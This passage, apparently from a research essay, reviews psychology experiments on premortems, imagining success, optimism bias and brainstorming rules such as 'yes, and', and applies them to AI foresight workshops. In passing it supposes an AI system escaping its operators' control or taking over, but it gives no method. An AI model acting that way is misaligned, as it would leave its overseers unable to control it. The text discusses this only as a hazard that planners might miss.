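There is less evidence on whether premortems lead to better results in practice. At Michigan Technological University, 52 Army cadets worked in teams on six field exercises that required planning under time pressure. They used a premortem in half the exercises and a standard military review in the others. With the premortem, teams committed fewer fouls and showed less fixation, the tendency to stick with an approach that isn't working. They took no longer to plan or carry out the exercise.

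The result with the cadets is encouraging, but they could see within minutes whether a plan had worked. A government that runs a premortem on its AI strategy may wait years to find out, and by then many other things will have changed.

Two more experiments in the same series compared premortems with a request for the worst-case scenario. When 72 people reviewed their group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods did not differ significantly in the number of reasons or solutions they produced. When 82 people reviewed a complex and unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons. A plan for living with advanced AI is surely closer to the unfamiliar one, so the second result may be more relevant.

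In both experiments, the two methods also led people to give different kinds of reasons. This may be because someone thinking of a worst case looks for an extreme outcome, while someone doing a premortem already has the outcome and looks for causes. The wording of a pessimistic premise can change which hazards people raise even when it doesn't change how many, so an organiser who only counts the hazards on each list would miss the difference.

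### Imagining success instead

A team can also assume that its plan has succeeded and explain why. *Pre-mortems* (2018), a post on the British government's digital health blog, describes a team that did both. Just before a private beta (a limited trial) of a new service, the team imagined its project as a complete disaster and as a great success, then worked out how each had come about. Researchers have compared these two assumptions directly.

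Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, gave 53 students a plan for dealing with a possible security breach at their university. Under the plan, the IT department would tell everyone to change their email password within five days or lose network access. One group assumed that the plan had failed completely. Another assumed that it had succeeded completely, which the researchers called a "promortem", and a control group did an unrelated task. Everyone rated their confidence in the plan from 0 to 100 before and after.

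Confidence fell more in the premortem group than in either of the others, and only the premortem group differed from the control group. Assuming success did not make students noticeably more confident than doing an irrelevant task, perhaps because they already expected the plan to succeed. If people generally expect success, a positive premise may do harm more by leaving their overconfidence in place than by creating it. However, the groups were small, so the study could easily have missed a modest rise in confidence.

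The researchers ran a second experiment with 43 students to see whether people should do premortems alone or in a group. They found no significant difference in confidence. They reported only confidence and understanding, not how many problems each group raised.

Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2022) ran a much larger test in *Problems with Premortems*. They compared the premortem with the "preparade", in which people imagine a positive outcome and identify the reasons for it. The preparade is the closest laboratory match to a positive premise. Some participants did a "preflection", in which they imagined an outcome without being told to make it good or bad, and others did no exercise.

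Altogether 2,345 people took part, in a pilot and three preregistered studies, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans in advance.

| Study | People | Task | Paid for results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 937 | Predicting the NBA basketball playoffs | Yes |
| 2 | 708 | Making fantasy football predictions | Yes |
| 3 | 615 | Achieving a health goal | No |
| Pilot | 85 | Solving anagrams | Yes |

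A poster by Gandhi et al. (2021) describes the procedure. Participants made a prediction or set a goal, then listed at least two reasons for the outcome they had imagined. They could then try to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing their prediction. They rated their confidence at the end, except in the pilot, where they rated it before they could try to improve their results.

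The premortem lowered confidence, as its supporters would expect, especially compared with the preparade. But people who imagined failure were more likely to attribute it to things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, than to their own skill or effort. Gandhi and colleagues call this a self-serving bias and conclude that a method for reducing one bias can make another worse.

Some of these explanations are reasonable. People who predict basketball results don't control the players, and an injury to a star is a good reason for a prediction to fail. But the difference between the groups looks self-serving, because luck should matter about as much to a correct prediction as to a wrong one. The people who imagined failure may have been too easy on themselves, and those who imagined success may also have taken too much credit.

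This result slightly supports using positive premises. Kokotajlo worried that entrants in the Future of Life Institute's contest would explain a good future by convenient facts that nobody can change. In these experiments, the people who imagined success leaned more towards causes they could control. But they were explaining their own success, which gave them a motive to mention their skill. An entrant explaining how humanity survived has no such motive, and may still attribute the outcome to luck.

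The researchers found no difference between the groups in whether people took action to improve their results. This is awkward for a method meant to make plans more successful. In Klein's defence, his procedure ends with a project manager revising the plan, while the people in these studies were pursuing individual predictions and goals. The poster also cites an unpublished 2019 manuscript by Klein and two co-authors on the misuse of premortems on Wall Street.

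No full paper seems to have followed. The work won an award from the Academy of Management in 2022, and Gandhi (2023) listed "Debiasing and the Law of Unintended Consequences", by the same three authors, as in progress on her CV. Gandhi (2025), a later CV, does not include it among her publications, working papers or selected current research. The studies' size and preregistration make their findings more credible. But without a full account of how the researchers classified people's reasons, the finding about blame deserves more caution than the one about confidence, which other researchers had also found.

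### AI developers explaining their own failure

Suppose an AI company asks its engineers to assume that their new model has caused a disaster. If they respond as Gandhi and colleagues' participants did, they will tend to blame other people or bad luck. They might write that a competitor forced them to hurry, criminals stole the model, or a hospital ignored the instructions. They would be less likely to write that they skipped a test to meet a deadline, or that a manager overruled the person who objected.

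Thieves and careless customers belong on the list of hazards. But the company has the most power over its own conduct, so a premortem that leaves that conduct out omits the hazards that are easiest to fix. It could even encourage a worse decision, because a company that sees its competitors as the main cause of a future disaster may decide to move faster to stay ahead of them.

The bias might be stronger in a company than in an experiment about anagrams. An engineer who writes that her team hid a bad test result is accusing her colleagues, and perhaps creating a document that a court could later read. But the bias might also be weaker, because engineers know far more about their model than most people know about the NBA playoffs, and professional habits may make them more willing to examine their own mistakes. None of these experiments asked people to explain the failure of a real AI system,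 so they can only suggest what to look for.

Including outsiders, such as regulators, could help. If the company blames the regulators for vague rules and the regulators blame the company for poor testing, both problems end up on the list. In a premortem held entirely inside the company, the leader could instead ask for two lists, one of things the company did and one of things that happened to it.

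In a general workshop on AI in 2045, by contrast, most participants would not be explaining their own failure, so they would have less reason to protect themselves and might readily blame AI companies. But if none of them knows what goes wrong inside such a company, they may write only that developers were greedy or careless.

### When a longer list raises confidence

Sanna and Schwarz, in *Integrating Temporal Biases* (2004), found that people can become less worried when they list more reasons for failure. They asked 227 psychology students about a real exam 28 days before it, a few minutes before it or just after they learned their grades. Some students listed three or twelve things that might lead them to do well, others listed three or twelve that might lead them to do badly, and a control group listed nothing.

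Students could easily think of three reasons they might fail, but those who had to find twelve struggled and managed about ten on average. They seem to have taken this difficulty as evidence that failure was unlikely.

The effect appeared in their study plans. The researchers combined two questions about study time into a forecast in days, where a higher number is more optimistic. Students who answered similar questions about their actual studying, a few minutes before the exam, averaged only 0.3.

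| What students listed 28 days before the exam | Average forecast |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.4 |
| 3 reasons for success | 4.7 |
| 12 reasons for failure | 4.5 |
| 3 reasons for failure | 1.1 |
| 12 reasons for success | 1.4 |

Listing a few reasons for failure made the students' forecasts much more realistic, but listing many left them as optimistic as students who listed nothing or three reasons for success. The students' confidence in their grades followed a similar pattern. Four weeks before the exam, those who listed nothing averaged 8.2 on an 11-point scale, compared with 6.9 for those who listed three reasons for failure and 7.0 for those who listed twelve reasons for success.

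As with Keysor and colleagues' promortem, listing three reasons for success made little difference to forecasts about a distant event. Sanna and Schwarz consider this consistent with earlier research, in which people planning well ahead were already focused on success.

The groups were small, with the 227 students divided among 20 combinations of list, timing and exam result, or about 11 students in each. Exams are also familiar, and students have a good idea of how people fail them. The results are more a reason to be careful about the length of a list than a basis for choosing an exact number.

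Klein's procedure partly avoids the problem. He asks people for every reason they can think of but sets no quota, so they can stop when it becomes difficult. The group then combines the lists. If ten people each list four reasons and none overlap, the group has 40 without anyone struggling to think of a twelfth. A facilitator who requires a dozen hazards from each person could undo this advantage.

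People may struggle to think of even a few unfamiliar hazards. A hospital manager could easily name three ways a software update could go wrong. But if she spent ten minutes trying and failing to imagine how an AI system could escape its operators' control, she might decide that it couldn't happen. She would be mistaking her own lack of knowledge about AI for evidence that it was safe. Giving her an example or a short briefing first might prevent this mistake, but it would also influence which hazards she thought of.

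The same mechanism could make a demanding positive exercise less reassuring than it looks. The Future of Life Institute's contest required a timeline of at least 48 events. An entrant who struggled to find the last twenty might have finished with less faith in a good future than someone who had listed three reasons for hope. The organisers could have tested this by asking entrants, before and after they wrote the timeline, how likely they thought a good future was.

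Sanna and Schwarz measured forecasts and feelings, though, and a written list can also help people other than its writer. Someone who struggles to list ten hazards may come away thinking that the plan is safe, but a colleague who reads the list still has ten hazards to investigate. The colleague may also judge the plan better, because they aren't misled by the effort of thinking of the hazards.

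## What imagining success does to judgement

Sanna and Schwarz's students took the difficulty of listing reasons as a sign of how their exam would go. Imagining a good outcome can distort judgement in other ways. Psychologists have mostly studied these effects in individuals, with tasks such as predicting a baseball season or planning an essay. Few of these experiments are about AI, but they have an advantage over the AI workshops because the researchers randomly assigned what each participant imagined.

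### Explaining an outcome makes it seem likelier

In *Social Explanation and Social Expectation* (1977), Lee Ross and colleagues gave people detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain in writing why a patient might later do a particular thing, such as commit suicide or contribute to the Peace Corps. Participants knew the event was hypothetical, but those who had explained it thought it more likely to happen, an effect psychologists call explanation bias.

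Simply imagining an event may be enough to make it seem more likely. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, proposed that an event seems more likely once it is easier to imagine, and tested the idea by asking students to imagine Jimmy Carter winning the presidential election. The bias can also last. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, cite an experiment in which people were still more confident in a theory a week after explaining it. An official could therefore return from a workshop about a good future in 2045 more confident in that future than the discussion justified.

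Hirt and Markman think that people who have found one plausible explanation stop looking for others. To test a remedy, they recruited 115 baseball fans early in the 1993 season. The fans read reports on the seven teams in one division. Most then imagined that the Montreal Expos had finished first and wrote down evidence that might explain it. Some did the same for a second team.

| What the fans explained | Average judged chance of the Expos finishing first |
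|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| A win by the Expos | 69% |
| The Expos, then the St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
| The Expos, then the Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| The Expos, then a team of the fan's choice | 45% |
| The Expos, then the Florida Marlins | 64% |

Explaining a win by a believable rival removed most or all of the bias, but explaining one by the Marlins, a new team that hardly anyone expected to do well, made no significant difference.

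The fans also predicted the final order of the teams. Those who had explained a win by the Cardinals or the Cubs didn't rank that team any higher. But they ranked the Philadelphia Phillies about second on average, while fans who had explained only an Expos win ranked them about third. Nobody had asked them to think about the Phillies, who went on to win the division, so considering one alternative had apparently reminded them of another.

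A facilitator could copy this by asking a group to explain a good 2045 and then a different one, but the second future would have to seem plausible. Economists who find an AI takeover as implausible as the fans found a Marlins win might explain it and remain just as confident as before. They would probably gain more from explaining a failure they already find believable, such as a lasting monopoly, which might remind them of other failures. It still might not lead them to consider a takeover. The Phillies were easy for the fans to think of, since they were leading the division at the time, and a takeover might not come to mind as easily for these economists.

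Another of Hirt and Markman's experiments comes closer to showing how people could overlook a hazard. They gave 307 students information about one successful and one unsuccessful fire fighter, balanced so that it showed no link between taking risks and doing the job well. Some students had to explain why risk-takers might make better fire fighters. When these students later justified their own opinions, 9 per cent mentioned that risk-taking might make someone worse at the job, compared with 35 per cent of a control group that had explained nothing. The students were giving reasons for an estimate, so some may have thought of the danger and left it out, but the explanation task still changed what they wrote.

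Asking for several good futures may correct only part of the problem. In an experiment with 548 students, Hirt and Markman asked some to explain two versions of one team's win in a football game, one narrow and one convincing. This removed the bias from their predictions, but they still remembered more of the facts that favoured that team. By analogy, the World Economic Forum's six positive visions might keep people from becoming too confident in any one of them, but not remind them of the facts that count against all six.

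### Positive fantasies and their obstacles

People can enjoy fantasizing about success without the effort of explaining how it would happen. In *Wishful Information Preference*, Kappes and Oettingen (2012) use "positive fantasies" to mean images of an ideal future that comes about easily and smoothly. They suspected that people protect these images by avoiding bad news.

In one experiment, 188 Americans chose the trips they would most and least like to take from a list of 12 destinations, leaving out any they were likely to take within a year. Half then imagined one of these trips going wonderfully from the first day to the last. The others imagined a trip while asking themselves whether everything really was wonderful and went smoothly. Finally, everyone picked one of five traveller reviews to read, rated from one star to five.

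Among people imagining the trip they wanted, those with the purely positive fantasy chose reviews averaging 4.2 stars, compared with 3.6 for those who had asked questions. The type of fantasy made no significant difference when people imagined a trip they didn't want.

Kappes and Oettingen found a similar pattern in experiments on high-heeled shoes and the stock market, although some of the differences were only marginally significant. The pattern appeared mainly in people who were not serious about acting on the fantasy. Many workshop guests are in that position, since they will never run the AI programme they are imagining. An official already committed to the programme may be no more open to bad news, because earlier research found that people carrying out a decision also prefer information that supports it.

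All three experiments compared positive fantasies with questioning ones, and none included a group that didn't fantasize. So it isn't clear whether the positive fantasy increased the preference for good news or the questions reduced it. This may not matter much to a facilitator, because the questioning group still imagined a desirable future and needed only a few extra sentences of instructions.

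Mental contrasting is a more structured way to combine a wish with its obstacles. Oettingen, Pak and Schnetter (2001), in *Self-Regulation of Goal Setting*, asked 136 female students in Berlin to name their most important problem with another person and to estimate the chance of a happy ending. Each student listed four good things about a happy ending and four obstacles to it. Then the instructions differed:

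- The contrasting group wrote at length about two of the good things and two of the obstacles, alternating between them and starting with a good thing.
- Another group wrote only about the good things.
- The remaining group wrote only about the obstacles.

Afterwards, the students chose four of eight unfinished sentences to complete. Half of the eight prompted them to make a plan. In the contrasting group, students who thought their chances were better made more plans, with a correlation of 0.44. In the other two groups the correlation was zero, so students who thought their chances were poor planned about as much as those who thought their chances were good.

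Oettingen and colleagues argue that the wish has to come first, because people see the obstacle as standing in their way only after they have thought about what they want. Jungk and Müllert's future workshop reverses this order, beginning with complaints. But the Berlin experiment measured each student's commitment to a personal goal, so it doesn't show that the workshop's order is wrong.

It also doesn't show that mental contrasting helps people find obstacles, because every student had to list four, including those who then wrote only about the happy ending. Listing obstacles did not make students plan realistically unless they also thought about them alongside the wish. A ministry could likewise receive a timeline from a workshop that records every hazard and take no account of them.

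People can also use the technique on fears. *Mental contrasting of a negative future facilitates COVID 19 preventative behaviors* (2024) reports that people who used it on a feared future did more to prevent infection than people who only imagined one.

### High benefits make risks look smaller

In surveys, people usually associate high benefits with low risks, even though useful technologies can be dangerous and people tend to tolerate great danger only when they get something in return. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) explains this by a mental shortcut, the affect heuristic, in which people base both judgements on their general feeling about something. If they like solar power, they rate it as both useful and safe.

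If the explanation is right, people should rely on the shortcut more when they are in a hurry. Finucane and colleagues had 54 students rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants. Some students had unlimited time, while others had about five seconds per rating. The average correlation between risk and benefit ratings was -0.12 without time pressure and -0.37 with it. For alcoholic drinks, the correlations were 0.07 and -0.71. But when the researchers calculated a correlation for each student across the items, the difference between the groups was smaller and of borderline statistical significance.

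Their other experiment tested the shortcut more directly by giving people information about the risks or benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives (Slovic, 2009, *Affect, Reason, and Decision Making*). People who learned that a technology's benefits were high judged its risks to be lower, although they had learned nothing new about the risks. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, a replication with two larger studies, again found a strong negative relationship between judged risks and judged benefits.

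This is a reason to be cautious about opening a workshop with a description of abundance, especially if participants then have only a few minutes to rate a list of hazards. The shortcut could be particularly misleading with AI, because the same abilities may produce both the benefits and the dangers. An AI system that could multiply the world economy by twenty would also do far more damage if misused than one that only drafts emails.

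However, a large promised benefit doesn't persuade everyone. RAND's Rising Choir group spent part of the morning doubting the twentyfold growth it was told about. Also, the affect heuristic concerns how risky something seems, so it is more likely to affect how people rate a hazard than whether they think of it.

### Worst cases that people write down and ignore

Optimism bias is the tendency to expect the future to turn out better than the evidence warrants. A familiar example is underestimating how long work will take to finish, and an obvious remedy is to have people imagine what could go wrong. *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000) tested this remedy on 81 students, each with an assignment due within three weeks.

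The students described how they would complete it. Depending on their group, they had to assume everything would go as well as possible, assume everything would go as badly as possible, or be realistic. They said when they would finish if the scenario came true, and then when they actually expected to finish. The researchers telephoned them after the deadline to find out what had happened.

| Average for each group | Best case | Realistic | Worst case |
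|---|---|---|---|
| Problems mentioned | 0.13 | 0.48 | 5.85 |
| Finish if the scenario came true | 2.4 days early | 1.4 days early | 0.7 days late |
| Finish they actually expected | 1.5 days early | 1.1 days early | 1.4 days early |
| Actual finish | 0.5 days late | 0.3 days early | 0.1 days early |

Students who wrote a worst case mentioned about twelve times as many problems as those who were trying to be realistic, but the two groups expected to finish at about the same time. No student in any group expected to miss the deadline, but a fifth missed it.

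Low plausibility may not be why students in the worst-case group ignored their scenarios, although they did find them less plausible than the other groups found theirs. In later experiments, people disregarded pessimistic scenarios however plausible they were, and the results suggested that they did so because they wanted to see their own future in a good light.

The top row of the table matters most for hazard identification. Students told to assume the worst listed many more problems than those trying to be realistic. Telling students to assume the best made little difference, because the realistic group had hardly mentioned any problems to begin with. This fits Keysor and colleagues' finding that assuming success did not noticeably raise confidence. If ordinary planning already resembles a best case, assuming success can hide few additional problems, and organisers who drop that assumption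 without asking about failure may not gain much.

The bottom rows seem to conflict with the research on premortems, in which imagining failure lowered people's confidence. One possible explanation is that people respond differently when the plan is their own. Veinott and colleagues' students judged a lockdown plan that somebody else had written, whereas Newby-Clark and colleagues' students predicted when they would finish their own work. In a later experiment, Newby-Clark and colleagues found that people did take pessimistic scenarios into account when predicting when someone else would finish. But Sanna and Schwarz's students became more realistic about their own exam after listing three reasons for failure, so ownership can't fully explain the difference.

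An AI company's engineers might therefore write an excellent list of ways their model could cause harm and still release the model on the original date. A regulator who read the same list might take it more seriously.

Backcasting from a success may bring obstacles to mind even without an instruction to be pessimistic. In *Backward planning*, people who planned a task from finish to start predicted later completion times than people who planned forwards, and they seemed to pay more attention to possible delays. The result supports this idea, although the tasks were personal ones with known steps.

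### Is optimism bias real?

Much of the evidence for optimism bias comes from surveys in which people compare their own chances with an average person's. Most say they are less likely than average to get divorced or fall seriously ill, which researchers have taken as proof that many of them are wrong. In *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events*, Harris and Hahn (2011) showed that people who judged their own risks perfectly could give the same answers.

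Suppose that 5 people in 100 will get a disease, and that everyone somehow knows their own fate. The survey has a scale from -3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely). The 95 people who will stay healthy have a risk of zero, slightly below the average of 5 per cent, so they answer -1. The 5 who will fall ill are far above the average, but the scale stops at +3. The mean answer is:

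(95 × -1 + 5 × 3) / 100 = -0.8

The group looks optimistic, although nobody has made a mistake. A small survey that happened to include none of the 5 unlucky people could make the group look even more optimistic. The same arithmetic makes people look pessimistic about rare good events, such as winning a prize, because most of them correctly say they are less likely than average to win.

James Shepperd and colleagues (2013) replied in *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* that the criticism mainly applies to one way of measuring the bias, in which researchers average a group's comparisons of themselves with other people. The criticism is much weaker when researchers can compare predictions with what happened. Newby-Clark and colleagues made that comparison and found that 67 per cent of their students finished later than they had predicted.

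The reply is convincing for homework, but it doesn't help much with AI in 2045, because nobody can check yet whether the participants were right. A workshop that lists few catastrophes may be too optimistic, or its members may have judged correctly that catastrophes are unlikely. Even if they judged correctly, the list would be incomplete, because it should also include improbable hazards.

### Stories about AI and other distant risks

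In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) directly tested some critics' claim that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms such as discrimination and misinformation. In three experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits.

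The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more regardless. This is mildly reassuring for an organiser who wants to mention loss of control at a workshop on jobs.

The headlines about benefits were closer to a positive premise, but participants didn't have to accept the good news, build on it or explain how it came about, as they would in a workshop. Explanation bias therefore had little chance to operate. The researchers also chose which harms to ask about. Someone may be very worried about misinformation when a survey asks about it, yet not mention it when asked to list harms.

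In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people do more of the imagining themselves. Their system uses AI to help someone write a story about their own life in a possible future. It takes a few details about the person, proposes an opening and suggests how to continue whenever the writer pauses. The risks in the stories had nothing to do with AI. In one experiment, with 1,007 Americans, the story was about a 14-month wait for a specialist after cuts to science funding, and in the other, with 894 participants, it was about a cyberattack on satellites.

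Writing these stories made the risks feel closer than reading an expert's story on the same subject did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. The differences were 0.80 and 0.90 compared with using the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Policy views changed less consistently. Support for satellite security rose clearly, but support for science funding rose only a little compared with the expert's story, and the difference from the unrelated writing was not significant.

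The participants' comments are more useful than these averages for identifying hazards. About a third of those who said what had worked in the satellite story said they noticed how much they depended on satellites, often for card and phone payments. One had not expected to rely on them until "navigating a night in my life". A similar exercise might have helped participants in the invented hospital session consider the hospital's dependence on one supplier.

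Some writers, however, became so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy, and one found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Ashkinaze and colleagues tested only negative futures and recommend trying positive ones. A vivid story about a day in a good 2045 might reveal the same hidden dependencies, because the payments have to work there too, but a writer has less reason to notice a system that never fails.

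### From one person's judgement to a group's list

Most of these experiments measured how likely, how close or how risky something seemed to one person. None measured a group's list of hazards, which is what a workshop produces. Only two results come close, one from the fire-fighter experiment, where an explanation reduced mentions of the opposite possibility, and one from the students' assignments, where a worst case multiplied mentions of problems.

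A group could make up for some of what its members miss, because a hazard gets onto the list if just one person raises it. Suppose twelve people think independently, and explaining a good future reduces each person's chance of mentioning a certain hazard from 35 to 9 per cent, as in the fire-fighter experiment. The chance that at least one of them mentions it falls from over 99 per cent to 68 per cent, which is proportionally a much smaller drop than the individual one. A group helps less with an obscure hazard. If each person's chance falls in the same proportion, from 1 per cent to about a quarter of 1 per cent, the group's chance falls from 11 to 3 per cent.

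This arithmetic overestimates how much groups find, because people in a discussion don't think independently. In *Collaborative planning and prediction*, people predicted when they would complete group projects, first alone and then together. They were too optimistic both times, but more so after the discussion, and the researchers traced the difference to the information people concentrated on. If twelve participants hear the same persuasive account of how AI turned out well, they may all stop looking for risks at the same point, and the group will then find little more than one member would have found alone.

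## Brainstorming without criticism and the "yes, and" rule

If one persuasive story can stop a group from looking for risks, the rules of the discussion matter as well as the premise. A common rule is to build on others' ideas and hold back criticism. It goes back to Alex Osborn, an American advertising executive who wrote about brainstorming in the 1940s. The similar "yes, and" rule comes from improvised theatre. Mandated optimism resembles both, because participants have to accept a premise and add to it.

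### Osborn wanted criticism the next day

Osborn set out four rules in *Your Creative Power* (1948), and IO+'s *The value of a good brainstorm and how to make it work* quotes them in full. In short:

- Nobody judges ideas during the session. "Criticism of ideas will be withheld until the next day."
- Wild ideas are welcome, because it is easier to tone an idea down than to think one up.
- The group should produce as many ideas as it can.
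- Participants should improve and combine each other's ideas as well as adding their own.

Osborn meant to postpone criticism, not ban it. Sosa (2020), in *Retrospective and Prospective of the Study of Design Creativity*, returns to a 1963 edition of Osborn's work and finds a much fuller procedure than most people remember. Osborn wanted new ideas to get "the most impartial scrutiny" and treated a session's output as a checklist of leads to evaluate later. Participants received a one-page memo at least two days ahead. They were supposed to think alone, then as a group, then alone again, and the organiser asked for their afterthoughts the next day.

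A workshop that forbids criticism for an afternoon and then publishes its timeline skips the second half of this method, which is evaluating the ideas. If the invented hospital session had included an evaluation the next day, the engineer would have had a natural occasion to mention the dependence on one supplier. But people who evaluate a list of ideas will mostly look for faults in individual items, and they could easily miss a danger that doesn't belong to any single item.

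Osborn also thought brainstorming suited specific problems, so that everyone could aim at a single target. The question "How did AI turn out well by 2045?" is too broad to provide one.

### What "yes, and" forbids

The University of Michigan's *No kidding* describes "yes, and" as the most widely cited principle of improvisation training. A performer accepts whatever information a partner offers, then adds something. If one actor says they are on a submarine, the other doesn't reply that it looks more like a bus.

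Suppose someone in a workshop says, "AI tutors reach every child." Here are two possible replies:

- "Yes, and each tutor speaks the language the child speaks at home, so children who move to a new country don't fall behind."
- "Yes, and each tutor keeps a record of every mistake a child makes from the age of five, and employers start buying the records."

Both replies follow the rule. The reply about language adds a benefit, while the one about records adds a harmful consequence. The harm even depends on the premise, since the records cover everyone only because the tutors reached everyone.

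The "yes, and" rule bans denying the premise but lets people add bad consequences. "No, villages without electricity won't get a tutor" breaks the rule, but it also contains a hazard, unequal access. The group would lose that hazard unless someone rephrased the objection as "Yes, and the last villages got their tutors fifteen years after the first."

Improvisers who follow the "yes, and" rule can take a scene anywhere, including into disaster. If workshop participants who follow the same rule can't, the limit comes from the workshop's positive premise.

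Facilitators may also enforce more than the rule requires. *Negotiation research you can use*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, reports that facilitators at the design firm IDEO have been known to ring a bell when someone is negative about another person's idea. A facilitator might well ring the bell at the reply about school records, although that reply doesn't deny anything. Participants who expect the bell would soon learn to mention only benefits. A facilitator who wants to hear about hazards could prevent this by giving a similar reply at the start as an example of what the rule allows.

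### Telling groups to criticise

Osborn believed that criticism makes people produce fewer ideas. Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues tested this belief in the United States and France in *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity* (2004). They asked groups of five to suggest ways to reduce traffic congestion around San Francisco or Paris. The 52 American groups were all women, and the 39 French groups were mostly women. In each group, one person took notes while the other four talked for 20 minutes.

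The researchers told every group to find as many good solutions as possible, and gave some groups no other instructions. They told the rest that freewheeling was welcome and that the best way to find good solutions was to produce many. They then told half of these groups not to criticise anyone's ideas, and the other half to debate and even criticise them.

| Average number of ideas | Minimal instructions | Told not to criticise | Told to debate and criticise |
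|---|---|---|---|
| Per American group | 19.8 | 23.7 | 24.8 |
| Per French group | 15.5 | 18.3 | 21.0 |
| Added afterwards by each American | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Added afterwards by each French participant | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

In both countries, the debating groups produced significantly more ideas than the groups given minimal instructions. But the debating groups had also been encouraged to freewheel, which may explain the difference. The fairest test of Osborn's belief compares them with the groups told to avoid criticism, and those two did not differ significantly in the number of ideas produced as a group.

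The difference became significant only when Nemeth and colleagues pooled the two countries and credited each speaker with a quarter of the group's ideas plus any that person added afterwards. On this measure, debaters averaged 7.4 ideas, compared with 6.9 for people who avoided criticism and 5.8 for those with minimal instructions. This calculation treated the four speakers in each group as independent cases even though they shared a group total, so the result is weaker than it looks. The experiment gives much stronger evidence that inviting criticism does no harm than that it helps.

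After the discussion, participants wrote down any solutions they had thought of during it but not mentioned, and any that had occurred to them since. The unmentioned ideas are particularly relevant to hazard identification. Americans in the debating groups reported more of them than Americans given minimal instructions, so permission to criticise did not lead people to share every idea they had.

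Nemeth and colleagues compared instructions but did not report how much people criticised each other. They suspect that competing views stimulate thought, but they distinguish real disagreement from the role-played disagreement of a devil's advocate.

### Criticism among allies and rivals

The effect of criticism may depend on whether people feel they are on the same side. In *Cooperative Criticism*, Curhan, Labuzova and Mehta (2021) ran 100 20-minute brainstorming sessions with more than 400 residents, workers, students, staff and alumni who had a stake in a controversial plan to redevelop land near the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

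The researchers told about half of the groups to be careful not to criticise anyone's ideas, and told the rest to feel free to do so. They also varied the task. Some groups only had to produce ideas, which made the setting cooperative. Others had to agree on one idea to highlight, which made the setting competitive.

In the cooperative setting, groups that could criticise produced 16 per cent more ideas, which outside experts rated 17 per cent more creative. In the competitive setting, they produced 16 per cent fewer ideas, which the experts rated 23 per cent less creative. Transcripts showed that criticism led to conflict only where groups had to choose a favourite.

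Walsh's *Should we allow criticism while brainstorming?* describes a laboratory study that gave everyone the same criticism, which ruled out the possibility that people had simply criticised more harshly when they were competing. Participants imagined settling a wage dispute between a union and a company that disagreed about future profits. One creative solution was to make the pay rise depend on profits, for example 9 per cent if they went up and 3 per cent if they fell. Compared with participants nobody had criticised, those criticised by a fellow union member were about twice as likely to suggest such a deal, and those criticised by a manager were somewhat less likely to.

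It took very little to make the redevelopment groups competitive. Many foresight exercises encourage competition at least as much by asking participants to agree on a single vision or vote for the best actions. The Partnership on AI's workshop brought trade unionists and AI companies together and ended its group work with a vote, so participants had conflicting interests and a choice to make. In a session like that, people might take a warning about a proposal as an attack on its supporters. An organiser could collect the hazards before anyone has a favourite proposal to defend, or let somebody else choose between the proposals.

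### Improvisation as a warm-up

An organiser could also use improvisation to loosen people up before the serious work. Peter Felsman, Sanuri Gunawardena and Colleen Seifert tested its effects in two experiments, published in 2020. PsyBlog's *Mental Health Is Improved By This Improvisation Technique* (2023) reports 205 participants. In one experiment, people spent 20 minutes either improvising or practising scripted theatre, and the improvisers were in a happier mood afterwards.

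The other experiment used a more sociable comparison group, whose members talked about a friend, discussed a film and demonstrated physical actions. The improvisers improved more in divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many solutions to a problem, but both groups felt better and became more comfortable with uncertainty. Felsman, Gunawardena and Seifert (2018), in *Improvisation Boosts Tolerance for Uncertainty and Divergent Thinking*, had already reported that improvisation didn't seem to raise tolerance of uncertainty more than a control activity did, and twenty minutes of friendly conversation may be enough to raise it.

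Making people comfortable with uncertainty isn't obviously a good goal for a facilitator. People who are comfortable with it may be more willing to explore a strange future but feel less need to ask what could go wrong in it. The experiments also tested a set of exercises together, so they don't isolate the effect of "yes, and".

### When the criticism is the product

The researchers in these studies counted ideas, rated their creativity or measured divergent thinking, but none counted hazards. Gallop and Bischoff's torpedo experiment, in which a panel scored risks, is a rare exception in research on brainstorming.

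A criticism often identifies a hazard. Suppose someone at an MIT session proposed a tower of laboratories and a neighbour replied that it would push up rents. A researcher counting ideas for the site would record the tower and might well leave out the rents, though the neighbour's remark is more valuable for hazard identification. A rule against criticism could therefore lead to more ideas but fewer hazards being identified, and the usual measures would show only the increase in ideas.

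One old brainstorming task comes closer to a foresight exercise. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, mention an experiment in which people imagined that everyone had an extra thumb on each hand and listed the consequences. These could be good or bad, as in a workshop with a fixed premise. A researcher could ask groups with and without a ban on criticism to list the consequences of AI tutors, then sort the answers into benefits and harms.

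### The cost of waiting to speak

Most experiments contradict Osborn's claim that the average person can think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Researchers usually pool the ideas of several people who worked separately, remove the duplicates and compare the total with that of a real group of the same size. In 18 of the 22 such experiments that Diehl and Stroebe reviewed, the people working separately produced more ideas. The other four, all with groups of two, found no difference.

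In one of their own experiments, 48 German schoolboys suggested ways to improve relations with foreign workers. When the boys expected the researchers to assess them individually, four working alone produced a combined average of 84 different ideas, compared with 32 for four working together. Those working alone also had more good ideas, about 13 compared with three.

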